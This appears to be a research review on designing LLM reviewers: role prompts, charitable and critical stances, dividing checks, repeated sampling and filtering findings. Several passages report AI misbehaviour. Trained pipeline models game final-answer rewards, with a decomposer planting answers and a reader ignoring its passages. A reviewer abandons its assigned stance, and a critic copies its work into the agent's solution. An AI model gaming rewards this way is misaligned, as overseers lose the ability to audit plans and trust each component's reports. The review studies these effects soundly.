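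Zhuang and colleagues hypothesise that a role helps only when the model correctly understands the profession and what its members know. They gave Qwen3 4B fuller descriptions of the expert in seven subjects where the role had hurt its performance. In anatomy, the loss shrank from 9 percent to 4. In business ethics, a loss of 5 percent became a gain of 2. Some recovery was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked subjects with poor results.

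Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They told 20 models to think step by step as an expert, such as a mathematician or an engineer, and tested them on seven benchmarks of maths, common sense and reading. The headline gain of 44 points comes from one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose score on algebra questions with five options rose from 23.2 to 67.3 percent.

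Without the role, Gemma scored barely better than random guessing on the algebra questions, yet it solved about 85 percent of another set of maths problems. The scoring program took the first piece of text that looked like an answer, so the role may have changed how Gemma presented its answers more than how well it did algebra. On a set of science and common-sense questions, Gemma scored 85.4 percent with no added text, 51.4 percent with a role and 32.8 percent with only "Let's think step by step". It seems unlikely that asking the model to think would reduce its ability that much, so these scores may also reflect how it presented its answers.

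For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and position in the prompt. They tested each of the 15 open models with two roles from a fixed list, each in three positions, and with two prompts that had no role. If the eight scores differed only by luck, one of the six role prompts would score highest 75 percent of the time. Across all the models, a role prompt beat both prompts without a role in about two thirds of cases. By this rough comparison, the two-thirds figure is no evidence that roles help. On GPT-4.1, the best role changed the score by −1.2 to +2.4 points on six of the benchmarks and raised it by 7.2 on the seventh. None of the 20 models was trained to reason at length before answering, although many current models are.

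Bad roles have a clearer effect than good ones. In a follow-up with six of the models, replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered every score. Asking GPT-4o mini to answer the algebra questions as a poet cut its score from 78.7 to 20.1 percent, though as a politician it scored 79.5, slightly better than with the best expert role. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on difficult academic questions. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and roles such as a layperson or a toddler often lowered it. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, told Penn Today that people expected roles to help when chat models first appeared, "but it matters less today".

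### Choosing the right expert

Matching the role to the task may bring a benefit that the average doesn't show. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried seven roles on two small models and five tests. Averaged over the roles, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 on Qwen3 8B. The table shows which role scored highest on each test.

| Test | Best role on Llama 3.1 8B | Best role on Qwen3 8B |
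|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Mathematician | Mathematician |
| Trivia | Teacher | Skeptic |
| School maths | Data scientist | Mathematician |
| Harder maths | Doctor | Software engineer |
| Medical exams | Doctor | Doctor |

The doctor role scored highest on medical exams with both models, but the mathematician role did not score highest on the harder maths test with either, and on Qwen three other roles beat it. Many of these differences are tiny. Scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies about 500 questions per test, so the doctor's lead over the mathematician on Llama is only two questions, too few to suggest that the doctor role is better at maths. The results do suggest that matching the profession to the subject is an unreliable way to choose a role. A poor match can also lower a score more than a good match raises it. For example, the software engineer role lowered Llama's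 score on medical exams from 60 to 54 percent.

These role prompts also gave the model a procedure to follow. The skeptic had to distrust its first answer and look for counterexamples, and the doctor had to list possible explanations and rule them out one by one. Either instruction would work without the role, so when a role prompt does help, the useful part may be the procedure.

### Expertise in style

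Expert roles affect open-ended answers more, but do not always improve them. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without roles on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 kinds of expert. Answers given with roles scored higher for depth of expertise but lower for clarity. The roles worked best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology.

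*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert roles raised the scores a judge model gave in five of eight task categories, including writing and science, but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Longer role descriptions lowered accuracy more. According to the paper, science scores rose because the role gave answers a structured format closer to the kind the judge model scores highly, not because it added facts.

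A review written like a transport economist's may persuade the employee more than a plain one without catching more errors. However, none of these experiments measured how many errors a reviewer caught, and a role may affect a model's ability to find errors in a report differently from its ability to answer exam questions.

Evidence from code review points towards giving reviewers detailed instructions. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a system that routes computer code to specialised prompts for security problems. These prompts contain guidance on particular kinds of flaw, not just a role title. When the researchers removed them, the system's performance fell to about the level of ordinary instructions. In the bus-lane case, this would mean replacing "You are an expert transport economist" with "Check that the journey times before and after the change cover the same months and the same hours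 of the day." Basil and colleagues also recommend task-specific instructions.

### Keeping a critical or charitable stance

Many review teams use roles to get a spread of opinion, with one reviewer attacking the work and another defending it. This depends on each reviewer keeping its stance. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether reviewers do so in a system that rates political statements, such as "Rent control policies reduce housing affordability for new tenants in the long run." Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played a critical reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a balanced one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a charitable one. All three received a fact-check of each statement. Each model reviewed 30 statements five times, producing 150 texts per role.

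Another model, Mistral Large, then judged whether each text tried to legitimise the statement, undermine it or do neither. By its judgement, the critical reviewer kept its stance in 80 percent of texts, the balanced reviewer in 89 percent and the charitable reviewer, played by Claude, in only 10 percent. Claude's other texts were split almost evenly between critical (69) and balanced (66). Because each role ran on a different model, it is unclear whether the charitable role is harder to keep or Claude is worse at keeping roles.

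This was partly due to the prompt, which told Claude to give statements the benefit of the doubt but also contained a rule that the fact-check "ALWAYS takes precedence". When Claude stopped being charitable to a statement that the fact-check contradicted, it was arguably following instructions. Dietrich therefore revised the prompt to ask the charitable reviewer to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in such statements. With the revised prompt, Claude kept to the role in 39 percent of texts, and Mistral Large, now also tested as a reviewer, did so in 67 percent.

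Each reviewer also scored the factual quality of the statement from −2 to +2. The table shows how often the reviewers kept their roles at each score, with the number of texts in brackets. Gemini's figures come from a separate test of the critical role.

| Score the reviewer gave | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | – | 100% (22) |
| −1, selectively distorted | 0% (71) | 31% (32) | 78% (72) |
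| 0, opinion or unverifiable | 51% (35) | 58% (55) | 0% (2) |
| +1, largely plausible | 100% (40) | 95% (57) | 0% (32) |
| +2, verified | 100% (4) | – | 0% (22) |

Claude never kept the charitable role in the 71 texts (75 by another count in the paper) where it judged a statement distorted. Gemini never kept the critical role for a statement it rated 0 or higher. Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its assigned role, and that prompts can't prevent this.

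The paper also argues that contradicting facts constrain a model more than supporting facts do, because at a score of −1 the critic kept its role in 78 percent of texts and the charitable reviewer in none. But a score of −1 favours the critic. The fair comparison is between Claude as the charitable reviewer at −1 and Gemini as the critic at +1, and neither kept its role in any text.

The table also may not show cause and effect. The reviewer wrote the text and gave the score in the same run, and the charitable prompt asked for generous scores, so a reviewer that abandons the role will tend to write harshly and score low. The table may therefore show one judgement expressed in two ways, rather than facts causing the reviewer to abandon the role. Changing the fact-check is a better test. On German statements, a different fact-checking service found nearly twice as many contradictions, and Claude's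 rate fell from 48 to 33 percent. The same switch made no clear difference on English statements, and it had no clear effect on Mistral in either language.

### Honesty or failure?

It is unclear whether a reviewer should keep its role in these cases. If Claude has just judged a statement to be selectively distorted, a text that legitimises it would mislead the reader. Likewise, a sceptical reviewer that finds nothing wrong with a correct figure for journey times has done its job if it says so, and objecting anyway would be a false alarm. Yang and colleagues' overcautious reviewer showed the harm that keeping a role too rigidly can do.

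A reviewer could also be both charitable and honest, for instance by explaining the real worry behind a false claim and then saying the claim is false. The revised prompt contained a similar instruction. But the classifier's definition of charity was an attempt to legitimise the statement's position, so it could have marked such a text as balanced. The zero may therefore overstate how completely Claude stopped being charitable.

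Honesty doesn't explain everything, though. Claude kept the charitable role in only half of the texts where it treated the statement as a matter of opinion or impossible to verify. It kept the role least often for ideologically charged English statements, at 18 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the other two kinds. These included the claim that cutting foreign aid to countries that don't align with US interests is prudent and fair, which a fact-check can hardly settle. Claude's own bias may have overridden the assigned opinion. When the models left the role under the revised prompt, Mistral mostly became neutral but Claude mostly switched to criticism, so a team that relies on a model as a defender may get a second critic without noticing.

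The comparison between the two models is less reliable than the 28-point gap suggests, because Mistral Large classified its own texts as well as Claude's. Dietrich chose it as classifier because it wasn't one of the original three reviewers, then added it as a reviewer. It may recognise charity more readily in its own texts than in Claude's, and no human raters checked its classifications. Mistral also judged far fewer statements to be distorted, 22 percent against nearly half for Claude. If Claude had given the same mix of scores as Mistral but kept to the role at its own rate for each score, its overall rate would have been about 59 percent instead of 39. Most of the gap therefore comes from Mistral's milder verdicts. It is unknown whether those verdicts were more charitable or just less accurate.

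For the bus-lane report, the simplest way to avoid the problem is to assign tasks instead of stances. A reviewer told to "find the source for every figure and quote it" has no position to defend, so the facts can't conflict with its role. Someone who needs the best case for a weak argument can ask for it separately from the review, labelled as advocacy.

### Pipelines that learn to ignore their roles

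Developers can also train several models together as a pipeline, in which each model passes its output to the next. The models can lose their distinct roles during this training, as they can during a long conversation. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small pipelines with rewards that depended only on the final answer.

In one pipeline, a model called the decomposer read a question and some supporting passages, then split the question into simpler ones for a much weaker model to answer. Its role was only to plan. Training raised accuracy by 31 points to 55 percent, while the share of the decomposer's questions that already contained the answer rose from 14 to 60 percent, so the weaker model had little to do except copy it.

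In the other pipeline, a reader had to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues tested it by swapping in a passage that implied the opposite answer. The reader followed the altered passage 86 percent of the time before training and 54 percent afterwards, close to the 51 percent expected from a reader that ignored the passage. It had learned to answer from memory because retrieval sometimes returned the wrong passage and memory was often more reliable. The accuracy of the final answers didn't reveal this change, since it had risen with training.

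To keep the models in their roles, Cao and colleagues measured how much the role prompt changes each model's predictions. For a possible next token, the effect of the role is:

u = log(probability with the role prompt) − log(probability with a neutral prompt)

Role Anchor penalises changes during training in u, the log of the ratio between a token's probability with the role prompt and its probability without it. If the role prompt raises the probability from 10 to 20 percent, u is log 2. If training changes these figures to 15 and 30 percent, u stays the same. If both become 15 percent, u is zero and the role prompt no longer affects that token's probability. The method first subtracts the average u over the most likely tokens, so that a uniform shift in u isn't penalised.

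With the penalty, the decomposer still planted answers in only about 14 percent of its questions, but accuracy rose by 6 points instead of 31. On average over three training runs, the penalty removed 86 percent of the original gain. The reader lost much less, with an accuracy of 38 percent compared with 45 without the penalty, and it followed altered passages 87 percent of the time.

Breaking a role is a problem when the role is the reason for having the extra model. A reader that ignores its passage will repeat an old fact after the source has changed, and nobody can audit a plan that already contains the answer. Someone who only wants correct answers might still reasonably prefer the versions that broke their roles. Neither pipeline included a reviewer, but the same incentive could affect one. If developers rewarded a writer and a reviewer only for the quality of the final report, the reviewer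 might learn to rewrite the report instead of listing its faults.

### Specialists made by training

Training can also create the specialisation that a prompt only describes. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small models as critics for coding agents, models that fix software by running commands and editing files. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the agent's work so far, named any serious mistake and suggested a direction. The researchers instructed it to leave the commands and code to the agent.

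The critic, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, first learned to imitate critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6. It then wrote ten critiques at a time, a judge model picked the best and the worst, and further training made critiques like the best one more likely. The researchers also ran the same small model with the critic's prompt but no training, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of the training. The table gives the percentage of 500 real software problems that each agent solved.

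| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

The untrained critic added 1.9 points on average and made one agent worse, while the trained critic added 10.2. A larger trained critic, with 8 billion parameters, did better with two of the agents. With the best trained critic for each agent, success rose by 5.6 to 16.0 points. For every critic, the researchers report results from the better of the two intervals between critiques, which slightly inflates all the gains but can't explain the difference between trained and untrained critics.

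Some of what the critics learned was basic. Before training, the larger critic followed the required format in 43 percent of its outputs and invented commands in 19 percent. After the first stage of training, the figures were 86 percent and zero. In 330 of the 354 cases where the untrained critic flagged an error, it said that the agent had failed to verify its work. *SecureReviewer* (2025) reports a similar problem in reviews of code for security flaws, where general models produced repetitive or meaningless comments until the researchers trained them on examples of such reviews.

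A prompt alone can produce a good critic. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training as a critic, raised the success rates of the two Qwen agents by about 18 points each, roughly three times as much as the trained 4-billion-parameter critic did. The advantage of training was a lower price. The whole system cost 3 or 4 cents per problem with the larger trained critic, compared with 17 to 27 cents with Opus.

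Opus was even more effective as a critic when Gandhi and colleagues let it suggest specific code. The agent, Qwen3 32B, then solved 40.6 percent of the problems instead of 26.8 percent. But in 23 of the 50 cases examined, the agent had copied more than 30 percent of the lines in its final solution from Opus, so the critic was doing much of the agent's work, as the decomposer had done for its weaker partner.

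These critics guided work in progress, and the agents they helped were fairly weak, so the gains may not carry over to a review of a finished report. The results still suggest that a company checking thousands of documents a day could save money by training a small reviewer on good examples. The city employee has only one report and access to a strong general model, so they would do better to write down what the reviewer should check than to train one.

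## Does dividing the checks among reviewers catch more errors?

A city employee with a written list of checks can give the whole list to one fresh session or divide it among several. Anthropic's guide implies that dividing it will usually work better. Pei Liu's credit-memo experiment tested a narrow version of that rule in October 2026. The reviewers had no expert roles, shared one underlying model and never saw one another's findings, so little varied except which checks each reviewer did.

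### Six requirements in one call or three

A program generated 300 short memos assessing credit applicants from records in a public credit card dataset, adding made-up details the dataset lacked, such as income and employment. Reviewers checked each memo against six written requirements. For example, the affordability calculation had to use the monthly income stated in the employment section, and all written-out arithmetic about income had to be correct.

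Because the program decided where to put the errors, Liu knew the right verdict for all 1,800 checks (300 memos times six requirements). A second program worked out the verdicts again from the finished text. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model than any in the test, then read the memos without seeing the answers. It disagreed on five checks at first, and after Liu clarified two requirements, all three sources agreed on everything. There were 1,136 sound checks and 664 defective ones, of three kinds:

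- 205 bare defects, where two statements conflict and the memo gives no reason
- 229 masked defects, where the wrong statement comes with its own explanation
- 230 arithmetic defects, where a sum or ratio is wrong

One memo with a masked defect gave the applicant's monthly income as 37,000 Taiwan dollars, then used 31,700 in the affordability test after subtracting 5,300 in occasional overtime. The subtraction is correct and excluding overtime sounds prudent, but the memo was required to use the stated income. All the defects tested were contradictions within a memo. They did not include nonexistent sources, like the journal article in the bus-lane report, or missing sections.

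Liu compared four arrangements:

- The single reviewer judged all six requirements in one call.
- The team was three instances of the same model, each judging two requirements in the same words.
- The scoped team divided the work in the same way, but each instance could also read the other four requirements, under a heading saying that other reviewers were judging them.
- The three draws were three runs of the single reviewer's prompt, which gave one reviewer as many calls as the team.

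Every reviewer had to consider each requirement once, explain in at most three sentences what it had compared, and not revisit its decision. Liu added this instruction because in a preliminary run, one model kept revising its reasoning until it ran out of space and gave no verdict on about 6 percent of calls. Each failed call would have lost six verdicts from the single reviewer but only two from a team member.

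### More defects caught, more false alarms

The table gives percentages, with the single reviewer first and the team second.

| Model | Masked defects caught | All defects caught | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.9 → 64.2 | 61.3 → 73.3 | 16.0 → 25.4 | 72.6 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.4 → 81.7 | 79.2 → 83.4 | 4.7 → 7.6 | 87.3 → 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.0 → 89.1 | 82.5 → 87.7 | 1.3 → 2.5 | 90.6 → 92.6 |
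| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 99.4 → 99.1 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 99.7 → 98.9 |

On the three models that had missed some masked defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of them. After correction for multiple tests, the gain was statistically significant on Qwen3.5 27B and Haiku but not on Qwen3.5 9B. The team also raised more false alarms on all four models, and the increase was significant on all but Haiku. Balanced accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens because each of its three instances read the whole memo.

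Sonnet's single reviewer missed only four defects and never flagged a sound check, so a team had almost no room to improve on it. Sonnet's team missed two more defects than the single reviewer did and raised 15 false alarms. The number of defects a single reviewer misses limits how many more a team can catch, but it doesn't limit how many false alarms the team can raise.

On the three weaker models, the team caught 3 to 13 percentage points more of the bare defects (those with no plausible excuse), although Liu had predicted from a pilot that it would do no better on them. Its advantage was therefore not limited to errors with a plausible excuse. The team may simply have been more likely to flag things.

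Signal detection theory offers a way to test that idea. Imagine that a reviewer gives each check a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. One number, d′, measures how well the scores separate defective checks from sound ones, and another, c, measures how high the threshold is:

- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. On Haiku, d′ is about 3.16 for the single reviewer and 3.12 for the team, so the team was no better at telling good statements from bad ones. But c falls from 0.65 to 0.40, which means the team objected on weaker evidence of an error. The two Qwen models show the same pattern.

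A lower threshold can explain even Haiku's rise in balanced accuracy. The single reviewer was cautious about flagging defects, with many more misses than false alarms. At its d′ of 3.16, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 94 percent, higher than the team's.

The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. The margin of error on Haiku is wide enough that better judgement could explain nearly all of the team's extra catches. The overall figures also combine opposite changes. Haiku's team caught 99 percent of defects in statements about the repayment record, instead of 80 percent, with no more false alarms. On income multiples, it caught 63 percent instead of 70 percent and raised more false alarms.

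The effect of dividing the work also depended on the instruction to decide each requirement once. Liu repeated the comparison without that instruction on 100 of the memos. On Qwen3.5 27B, the team's lead in defects caught shrank from 7.1 points to 0.4, and its excess of false alarms grew from 3.5 points to 12.3, partly because some team calls hit their length limit. On Haiku, the team's lead in defects caught grew from 2.2 points to 7.1.

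The single reviewer also improved when it could reason freely. Haiku's detection rate for masked defects rose by 7.5 points without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Someone who has told a reviewer to be brief might therefore remove that limit before adding more reviewers.

Two other studies that Liu describes also varied only the number of criteria per call. Peng and colleagues found that, on long records of coding agents' work, balanced accuracy fell once a call held four or five criteria, but it changed little on shorter reports. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a single call was as accurate as several on two yes-or-no checklists. Dividing the checks may therefore matter more when the material is long, which a test on a 1,100-word memo could not show.

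### What each reviewer knows about the others

Most of the Sonnet team's 15 false alarms had the same cause. The instance checking that the affordability calculation used the stated income flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to that income as using the wrong figure, because it had not been given the separate requirement covering such additions. The single reviewer had both requirements and didn't make this mistake.

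When Liu let each instance read the others' requirements, Sonnet's false-alarm rate fell from 1.3 to 0.3 percent. Haiku's fell from 2.5 to 1.3 percent, the same rate as a single Haiku reviewer, and Haiku still caught 88 percent of masked defects. The Haiku result is less certain because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The extra text may have helped by telling each instance what not to check, or the mention of other reviewers may have made it more cautious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

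The Qwen models benefited less. The 27B model's false-alarm rate fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points, and the 9B model's rose slightly. Some of the 9B model's errors were unrelated to how the checks were divided. In every arrangement, it flagged more than half of the sound income multiples because it treated a figure rounded to one decimal place as wrong.

Many of the team's false alarms pointed to real errors but listed them under the wrong requirement. On Haiku, 17 of the team's 28 false alarms quoted a sentence that was defective under another requirement, compared with 1 of the single reviewer's 15. Without such false alarms, Haiku's team raises no more than its single reviewer, and the team's excess on Qwen3.5 27B falls from 2.9 points to 1.1. Liu matched the sentences with a program and checked only twelve by hand, so the counts are approximate.

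A city employee who divides a review could therefore give each reviewer the full list of checks and mark the ones it must judge. In Liu's test, the full list added only about 160 to 250 tokens to each call.

### Asking one reviewer three times

A team of three reviewers gets three calls, so a fair comparison gives the single reviewer three calls too. Liu combined the single reviewer's three calls in two ways, flagging a check if at least two calls flagged it (majority) or if any call did. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of all defects caught, then the false-alarm rate.

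| Model | Team | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 / 25.4 | 58.9 / 14.0 | 85.4 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 83.4 / 7.6 | 84.0 / 4.8 | 95.6 / 17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.7 / 2.5 | 84.3 / 0.3 | 92.9 / 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.1 / 1.3 | 99.7 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.1 |

Accepting a flag from any single draw caught more defects than the team did on every model. On Haiku it caught 5 percentage points more of the defects with almost the same number of false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was 95.0 percent, against the team's 92.6. The majority rule cut Haiku's false alarms to about a quarter of the single reviewer's and still caught slightly more defects, though it missed more masked defects than the team did.

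Repetition helps because a model makes some different mistakes each time. Haiku's three draws disagreed on 11 percent of checks. Each draw raised false alarms on about 1 percent of sound checks, but seldom on the same ones, so a majority vote removed most of them. But the draws often missed the same defects. Each missed 17 to 20 percent, and all three missed the same 7 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if the misses had been independent. Asking again therefore recovers only defects that the model sometimes notices.

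The team, by contrast, checks each requirement only once. Each of its three calls covers a different question, so a careless mistake by one instance goes straight into the final review.

This comparison is most reliable for the Claude models. For the Qwen models, Liu used a more random setting for the three draws because they would otherwise have been nearly identical, and that setting may explain some of the differences. The three draws also used about three times as many tokens as the single reviewer, which was more than the team used. Liu did not plan the any-of-three comparison in advance, so it needs repeating on other documents.

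### When a missed defect costs enough

Whether the team is worth using depends on how common defects are and how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the share of checks that have a defect, M the cost of missing one and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per check is:

p × (1 − catch rate) × M + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × A

The team costs less than the single reviewer when:

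M/A > (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ rise in catch rate) × (1 − p)/p

For Haiku, the first fraction is about 0.22. If 2 percent of checks have a defect, (1 − p)/p is 0.98/0.02, or 49, and 0.22 × 49 is about 11. In 1,000 checks, with 20 defects, the team would catch roughly one more defect and raise 11 more false alarms. A missed defect must therefore cost more than 11 false alarms before the team pays. Liu gives these break-even values:

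| Model | 37% defective, as in the memos | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3 | 15 | 38 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.2 | 13 | 34 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 11 | 22 |

If the city employee needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, 34 false alarms take nearly three hours. That time could be worth spending to catch a wrong headline figure before the council votes, but not to catch a misdated footnote. Sonnet has no row because its team caught fewer defects than its single reviewer, so using the team would not be justified however much harm a missed defect could do.

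These values are imprecise. At 2 percent, the 95 percent interval for Qwen3.5 27B runs from 10 to 134. Every misfiled flag also counts as a false alarm, which probably makes the team look worse than it is. The values exclude the cost of the extra tokens.

The single call is also a weak baseline. Liu compared all the arrangements at a defect rate of 2 percent, weighting a miss between 1 and 200 times as heavily as a false alarm. A majority vote of three draws had the lowest weighted error until a miss counted as much as roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that, flagging a defect whenever any draw flagged one had the lowest weighted error. The team never had the lowest on any model, although on Qwen3.5 9B the ranking was too close to rely on.

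### The same trade in other documents

The memos were synthetic and short, but a study of longer documents found a similar trade-off. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors of 15 types in Chinese financial documents, such as tender announcements and insurance contracts. Small Qwen and DeepSeek models searched either for all 15 types together or for a single type in each call. When the models received the complete document, searching for a single type raised the average catch rate from 28 to 37 percent with examples in the prompt and from 28 to 38 percent without them. Precision fell from 37 to 16 percent with examples and from 32 to 12 percent without them.

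The scoring may explain part of that fall. A finding counted as correct only if it identified the right sentence and the right type of error. A model asked only about wrong units might find a wrong date and report it as a unit error, much like the misfiled flags in the credit memos, and that finding would count as incorrect.

When He and colleagues supplied the documents in chunks, the pattern reversed, and asking for one error type at a time caught fewer errors with higher precision. They also state that asking for all types together consistently gave a higher F1, but their chunked results contradict this. The statement may be careless, or the columns for the chunked documents may be mislabelled, so the reversal is weak evidence against the general pattern.

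Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, looked for places where a research paper and its published code disagree. A single instance tended to start from the paper and search the code for each claim, so it overlooked choices that appear only in the code. Their plain team worked in both directions, with some instances reading the paper and others the code. The percentages they report for GPT-5.4 match these counts, out of 92 known discrepancies:

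| Version | Real discrepancies found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 54 | 5 |
| One instance told to work in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Plain team | 69 | 24 |
| Full system without its filter | 75 | 26 |
| Full system | 74 | 5 |

One instance told to work in both directions achieved a third of the plain team's gain. When several instances divided that work, they found 10 more real discrepancies but also reported 13 more false findings. The credit memos showed the same trade-off with a weaker model and an easier task.

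### Filtering the findings

The last two rows of the table are more encouraging, because with the filter the full system reported 21 fewer false findings and lost only one real discrepancy. Raising the reporting threshold alone would normally lose more real findings, so the filter seems to have made the system better at telling real discrepancies from false ones.

The filter probably did so by checking whether each omission mattered, which the first reviewers had not checked. Code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, such as how to set up the software, and the plain team reported some of them as omissions. The filter gives examples of important details to the instance that reads the code, then has an instance that has read the paper discard details with little bearing on the paper's claims. For example, code for compressing a model is trivial unless the paper is about compression.

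A separate stage of the full system, in which the two sides clarify what the paper claims, also helped. Without it, the system reported 69 real discrepancies and 10 false ones. The full system used 7 percent more tokens than a single instance, while the plain team used 46 percent more. The full system needed fewer tokens than the plain team because its instances exchanged short structured files and recorded what they had already searched.

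Liu and colleagues also ran the system on 20 recent papers, where it reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones. The plain team reported 46 valid and 21 invalid, and a single instance reported 29 and 3. Another model helped classify the findings as valid or invalid. Nobody knows how many discrepancies all three versions missed.

A team of reviewers can raise fewer false alarms than one reviewer when its findings are filtered. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked mathematical models of planning problems, such as how many lorries a depot should send out, for subtle errors like allowing half a lorry. A coordinating instance sent each case to specialists in four kinds of error. Fixed rules then merged their findings, favouring the better-supported ones and dropping the weak ones.

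On 484 correct models, a single reviewer reported nothing wrong 48 percent of the time and OptArgus 85 percent. Without the final ranking and filtering rules, OptArgus's figure fell to 64 percent, so those rules supplied more than half of the gain. The system's first finding was the exact planted error 40 percent of the time with the specialists' detailed instructions, which include when not to report a problem, and 23 percent without them.

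OptArgus shows that a divided review need not raise many false alarms, but it does not test division alone, because even the version without the final rules had the coordinator and the specialist instructions. Its single reviewer also wrongly reported errors in more than half of the correct models, which left far more room for improvement than on the credit memos.

### Listing the facts before checking them

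A filter that removes false findings can't recover a defect that no reviewer noticed. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because they leave no wrong sentence to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 293 clinical notes that each lacked one fact with 112 complete notes. The notes were of the kind that AI tools write from recorded consultations.

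The usual remedies mostly made the judge model more likely to flag any note, complete or not. Asking it to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6 to 40.3 percent, but also raised the share of complete notes it flagged from 8.9 to 31.8 percent. Asking eight times and averaging the verdicts changed these figures only slightly, to 42.3 and 32.1 percent. Asking repeatedly had worked much better on the credit memos. The difference may be due to the task or to the voting rule, since averaging can hide a defect that the judge caught only once.

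Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the question:

1. One call reads the transcript of the consultation, without the note, and lists about 39 important facts.
2. An audit removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the incomplete notes and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The best ordinary judge, held to a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent, flagged 8.3 percent of the incomplete notes and 6.5 percent of the complete ones. The pipeline caught more incomplete notes and raised fewer false alarms, and changing the threshold could not have produced both improvements.

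To find out why, Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored an incomplete note lower than the complete version of the same note. Guessing would achieve this 50 percent of the time, and an ordinary judge did so 57.0 percent of the time. Adding the list of facts to the judge's prompt raised this to 63.4 percent, and a simpler version of the pipeline, which requires a verdict on each fact, reached 78.6 percent. The list therefore accounted for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest. Letting the ordinary judge reason at greater length raised its score only to 67.0 percent.

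A single instance can give separate verdicts. One call with instructions to list the facts and then check each one, and with plenty of room to reason, flagged 36.9 percent of incomplete notes and 6.2 percent of complete ones. It cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline when each consultation had one note. The pipeline had the advantage of identifying the missing fact in its flags, whereas the single call gave only a score.

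More checks can also make a review useless by raising too many false alarms. A cruder version tested each note against about 62 unaudited facts and flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes, because sensible notes don't record everything said in a consultation. Averaging the verdicts misses omissions, since one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, with the false-alarm rate at 2.1 percent, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6 percent.

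Both successful methods still missed most omissions. When the missing fact also appeared in passing elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of the 57 cases and the single call caught four. The pipeline resembles the way Fox and colleagues built their test, which may inflate its results. However, a doctor on the team judged ten disputed notes without knowing which system had produced which answer, and agreed with the pipeline every time. The single call's cut-off no longer worked on notes from commercial products, so the researchers had to set a new one.

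Working from the source first may also help with masked errors, because a reviewer that starts with a coherent explanation may never look for another. *VADE*, a system for producing professional test questions, has a second worker derive each answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis. *VADE* (2026) tested replacing this worker with inspectors that read the analysis alongside the evidence. The inspectors missed 16 of 28 defects in which the analysis was self-consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The comparison favours the second worker, because it used only defects that the second worker's method had already found.

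The employee could check the bus-lane report with a single model instance. In a new session, they could give it the transport department's documents and ask which figures and findings an honest summary would have to include. After it answers, they could show it the report and ask for a verdict on each item.

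## Does a different model catch what the first one missed?

When Pei Liu had Claude Haiku check the credit memos three times, all three runs missed the same 7 percent of defects. A fourth run would probably miss most of them again. A model from another company was trained differently, so it may catch some of what Haiku misses. It will help less the more its misses overlap with Haiku's.

### The arithmetic of overlap

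Two reviewers that each catch 40 percent of the errors in a report catch 64 percent together if their misses are unrelated, but only 40 percent if they find exactly the same errors.

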